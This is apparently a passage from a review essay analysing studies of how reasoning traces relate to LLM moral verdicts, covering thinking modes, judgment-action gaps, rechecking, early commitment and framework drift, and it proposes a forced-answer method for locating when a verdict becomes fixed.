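Reasoning could affect how a model judges a situation but not what it would do about it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B may have contributed to the illness by drinking, smoking or taking drugs, and Patient A has no such history. The models rated how responsible Patient B was and chose whether to give the kidney to Patient A, to Patient B or to one of them at random. About 68 percent of people in an earlier study chose Patient A, while most of the models nearly always chose random allocation.

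Seven of the twelve models could run with thinking on or off. In five of them, thinking raised the ratings of Patient B's responsibility, by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. In the other two, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite, it barely changed the ratings or lowered them slightly. But the higher ratings didn't lead the models to favor Patient A. Hosseini and colleagues report that the models overwhelmingly chose at random in both modes and that thinking, if anything, made them do so more often.

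Across all configurations tested, those with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4 percent of the time and those without it 24.7 percent. The two groups contain different models, so the 15-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Llama 4 Scout, which has no thinking mode, chose Patient A almost every time. There were at most 12 configurations without reasoning, so this one model accounts for at least 8 of that group's 24.7 points.

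Some of the choices also had little room to change with thinking on. Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney trial with thinking off, so thinking couldn't make random choices any more common. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, by contrast, chose Patient A in 33 percent of trials with thinking off, so that share could fall a lot. An average over all seven models would hide a large change in one or two of them.

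The ratings may also have moved more than the choices because a scale can show smaller changes. An average rating can rise by 0.7 points without changing the model's choices. The ratings also came from a separate set of scenarios, so Hosseini and colleagues' result doesn't establish that reasoning generally affects judgments more than actions.

Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's judgments and actions on the same scenarios. The model first judged, as an observer, which option was right, and it could reason before answering. Then it acted as the person in the scenario and replied with only a letter. On the scenarios selected for OLMo-3, the norm-breaking option had an average probability of 44 percent when the model acted and 26 percent when it judged. Some of this 18-point gap could come from taking the role of the person tempted, and some could come from allowing reasoning only before the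 judgment.

When OLMo-3 also had to give its judgment as an immediate letter, the gap between its judgments and actions on these scenarios shrank to 8.4 points. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from the model reasoning before one answer but not the other. With the temptation removed, a gap of 5.5 points remained, so temptation accounts for only about 3 of the 8.4 points.

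The effect of temptation also varied with training, even between models that started from the same weights. When the models answered immediately, temptation widened the gap between their actions and their judgments across all 586 scenarios by 1.8 points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 in Llama 3.1. Reblitz-Richardson detected no such effect in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same base model that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

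## What the reasoning text does when the verdict stays the same

In most of the experiments so far, more verdicts stayed the same after the reasoning than changed. An unchanged verdict can mean that the reasoning had no effect, or that it was a real check that happened to confirm the model's leaning. Suppose a model leans towards clearing the man in the Earl Grey case. It asks itself whether he made his girlfriend feel judged, decides that one gentle question isn't overbearing, and clears him. The check was real if the model would have blamed him for nagging her for an hour, but it made no difference if the model would have cleared him even then. The text is the same in both cases, so it gives only indirect evidence of which one occurred, such as how often a model questions itself and how soon it takes a side.

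### Rechecking the judgment

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking judge 1,200 Reddit posts, most of them edited versions, in the three structured prompt formats from the order test. They collected 9,831 traces, the thinking that reasoning models write before they answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each trace for whether the reasoning model rechecked its judgment, for example by questioning its first impression or making the best case for the person it went on to blame.

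Rechecking appeared in 45.8 percent of traces. On posts with rechecking in all three formats, verdicts agreed across formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent on posts with none. The three models also agreed with each other less often on posts with a lot of rechecking (24.6 percent, compared with 81.7 percent).

Rechecking might be a performance, with the model writing "but wait" out of habit and no effect on the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe QwQ-32B's reasoning this way because it cycles through alternatives, yet it had the highest overall flip rate of the four reasoning models they tested, 22.9 percent compared with 17.2 to 18.7 percent for the others. Alternatively, models might recheck because the quarrel is close, and verdicts on close quarrels are unstable anyway.

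They favor the second explanation for the overall pattern because models tend to recheck their judgments on the same posts, whereas a mere habit would appear on easy and hard posts alike. When one model rechecked its judgment of a post, other models did too 85.2 percent of the time.

How strong this clustering is depends on how common rechecking was overall. The paper puts it at 45.8 percent of traces in one place, but an appendix reports some rechecking in 85.6 percent. If the overall rate was 85.6 percent, then 85.2 percent would show no clustering.

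The agreement figures suggest that the lower rate is the relevant one. If 85.6 percent of traces contained rechecking, the remaining 14.4 percent in each format could cover at most 43.2 percent of posts for a given model, so it must have rechecked in all three formats on at least 56.8 percent. Verdicts agreed on only 37.9 percent of such posts. Even if they had agreed on 76.2 percent of all the others, the overall rate would be

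0.568 × 37.9 + 0.432 × 76.2 ≈ 54 percent,

but the three models actually gave the same verdict in all formats on about 65 percent of posts. The comparison therefore probably rests on a separate, stricter round of labelling. The main text and the appendix also report different results for their checks against human annotators, which fits this explanation.

If each model rechecked 45.8 percent of posts independently, a given other model would recheck the same post 45.8 percent of the time, and at least one of the two others would do so about 71 percent of the time (1 − 0.542²). If van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared traces within the same format, 85.2 percent is above both figures, but only modestly above 71 percent. The clustering and the low agreement between models on the posts that prompted the most rechecking both support the hard-case explanation.

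But a model could express doubt only in hard cases without the doubt affecting its verdict. People who write about difficult quarrels often express doubt, and the model may have learned to do the same. Rechecking could also cause some of the instability, if each "but wait" gives the model another chance to change its verdict at random. To test this, researchers could run the same model on the same post many times and compare the runs that contain rechecking with those that don't.

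The evidence against QwQ-32B is also mixed. It gave the same verdict in all three formats on 64.0 percent of posts, compared with 61.3 percent for DeepSeek R1, so it wasn't the least stable model by that measure.

In the appendix, Gemini also rated how serious the rechecking was, counting it as strong if the model engaged with an alternative in a way that could plausibly have changed its direction. Strong rechecking appeared in 50.0 percent of Claude's traces, 21.5 percent of DeepSeek R1's and 14.0 percent of QwQ-32B's. This rating comes closer to separating real checks from idle ones, but it still depends on how the text reads. Steered models wrote orderly arguments for verdicts that researchers had pushed them towards, so a convincing passage may not have affected the verdict.

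People who see only the final explanation have even less information. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 hedged about a third less in their explanations than in their thinking, while Claude hedged almost as much in its explanations.

### Taking a side early

The same appendix reports how often models showed "early commitment", taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before considering both people evenly. Gemini found this in 58.3 percent of traces overall. The rate was 51.2 percent for Claude, 55.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 68.4 percent for QwQ-32B.

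The result depends on where the analysis starts. Many traces open by retelling the story, so the labelling skips this summary. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead searched for the first phrase that took a stance, they found it within the first 15 percent of the whole text in only 8.9 percent of traces. The figure was 58.2 percent, almost the same as Gemini's rate, when they skipped the summary and used the first third of the remaining text.

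Gemini also had the final verdict when it labelled each trace, so it might have labelled a vague early remark as a commitment. This doesn't seem to have been a large problem. Human annotators who saw only the first third of each trace agreed with Gemini on 87 percent of a sample of 99 traces.

A bigger limitation is that the label records when a model took a side, not whether it stayed on that side. If a model blames the narrator in its second paragraph and clears him at the end, the trace still counts as early commitment. The appendix's figures imply that at least 43.9 percent of traces (58.3 + 85.6 − 100) contained both early commitment and some rechecking, but we can't tell from the published rates how often the rechecking changed the model's verdict.

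Early commitment varied little with the prompt format. The rate was 62.8 percent for the standard verdict-first prompt and 54.7 percent when the instructions moved to the system message but still asked for the verdict first. The overall average implies a rate of about 57 percent when the explanation came first. Asking for the explanation first evidently did little to make the models take a side later in their thinking, which may help explain why reasoning models remained sensitive to format.

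*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early commitment is associated with errors. Its 345 dilemmas come from medicine, business, journalism and politics, and each has several descriptions of a person called Character A. The model answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" when asked whether Character A would find an action acceptable. The correct answer is "yes" or "no" if the character puts one of two competing values first, and "ambiguous" if the character holds both equally.

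Lee, Kwon and colleagues define early commitment as settling on an answer early without thinking carefully, for example by reaching a conclusion after considering only one side. They also looked for "overcommitment", where the model keeps to that side and never properly considers the other. A language model judged whether each reasoning text from four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed these patterns. Both were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The researchers chart the rates but do not state the size of the difference.

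The association is partly built into the test. When the correct answer is "ambiguous", taking either side is an error, however carefully the model thinks. GPT-5 was right on 24.1 percent of these questions, compared with 95.4 percent when the character held both values but put one first. Lee, Kwon and colleagues also identified the two patterns by reading unsuccessful reasoning, so we would expect to find them there. The errors also concern someone else's values, and an early verdict isn't necessarily a mistake on a real dilemma with no agreed answer.

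They found that successful reasoning contained less rechecking than unsuccessful reasoning. This fits the hard-case explanation, that models question themselves most on the questions they find difficult.

They also found text that sounded less certain than the answer that followed. In one dilemma, debiting a customer's account would violate the customer's consent, but an employee called Carole would lose her job if the account wasn't debited. Qwen3-32B wrote that maybe the answer was no, then that maybe the character would see the debit as a necessary evil. It answered "no", although the correct answer was "ambiguous".

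### Moving from one kind of reason to another

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* looks for movement in the kinds of reasons a model gives. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each judged 1,200 short scenarios in four fixed steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at each step, including duty, consequences and character. If *f*ₜ is the framework with the most points at step *t*, the drift rate is

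drift = (number of times *f*ₜ₊₁ differs from *f*ₜ) / 3.

The average was between 55.4 and 57.7 percent, depending on the model, and only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of responses kept the same leading framework throughout.

The models switch often, but the rate is less striking than it sounds. If the leading framework were picked uniformly at random from the five at each step, it would change 80 percent of the time. The leading framework also typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis can count as a switch. Some switches may also reflect differences in what the four steps ask for. All three models moved towards consequences at the third step, and according to the study, the request for multiple perspectives may have prompted this.

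Switching frameworks need not change the verdict, because different frameworks often support the same one. In an example from the study's preliminary tests, GPT-4o judged the statement "I flushed the cat down the toilet." It considered intentions, then the harm to the animal, then respect for life, and concluded that the act was unacceptable. Its verdict is unlikely to have changed along the way, since each step can add a different kind of reason and still raise the log-odds of the same verdict. A model can also reverse its verdict without switching frameworks, for example when it considers only consequences and notices another person who would suffer. In the comparison of thinking modes, the stated framework changed more often than the verdict.

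There is some evidence that verdicts are less firm when the reasoning switches frameworks. The study tried three kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, on each of 40 responses from Llama and Qwen. The models' self-reports indicated that their judgment changed at least partly in 53 of 60 attempts on responses that had switched frameworks and in 41 of 60 on those that hadn't. The study gives *p* = 0.015, but that calculation treats all 120 attempts as independent even though each response was tested three times, so the evidence is weaker than the value suggests. The test also used outside arguments presented after the model had answered, and a verdict can be open to those even if the model's own reasoning never changed it.

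Restricting models to one framework changed some answers. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, average accuracy on the four-step task was 60.8 percent when the models could use any framework and 53.4 percent when they could use only one, so at least 7.4 percent of answers differed on average. But the restriction was part of the prompt, so it could have changed the models' initial leaning as well as their reasoning.

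### Asking for the verdict along the way

None of these measures can show when the verdict became fixed. A model can settle on a verdict at the start and state it only in the last line, after going through both sides. It can also write in its first sentence that the narrator is clearly at fault when it could still conclude that he is not.

Forcing an answer at successive points would distinguish these cases. Researchers would record a complete trace and cut it at the start, after 10 percent, after 20 percent and so on to the end. At each cut *t*, they would measure two things:

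*F*ₜ = the share of runs in which the model gives the original final verdict when it has to answer at once,

*C*ₜ = the share of runs in which it reaches that verdict when it resumes its reasoning and finishes normally.

Boppana and colleagues' forced answers on exam questions are a version of the first measure. For moral verdicts, the second measure is just as important, because a model forced to answer right after writing "the narrator is clearly at fault" will probably repeat that judgment. *F*ₜ would then be high even if the verdict was still open.

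| When the text states the verdict | Forced answers (*F*ₜ) | Completed reasoning (*C*ₜ) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | High from the start | High from the start | The verdict was fixed early and stated late |
| Early | High once stated | Well below 100 percent until later | The verdict was stated early but still open |
| Late | Low or mixed, then high | Mixed, then high | The verdict formed during the reasoning |

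Each cut needs many runs, and researchers should also check that forcing an answer doesn't change the verdict. The forced answer at the final cut should match the normal one, but in Reblitz-Richardson's check, GPT-OSS 20B's forced answers often didn't match.

The same measurements could help identify a real check. If the model raises a serious objection and then answers it, *F*ₜ should fall after the objection and recover after the reply. If *F*ₜ stays flat, the passage may have been idle, or the check may have found nothing wrong. Researchers could then change the fact being checked. In the Earl Grey case, they could have the man nag his girlfriend for an hour, then cut the new reasoning just before and just after the model considers whether he was overbearing. If the forced verdict clears him at the first cut and blames him at the second, the model is using the check. If the verdict blames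 him at both cuts, the model took the nagging into account before writing about it.
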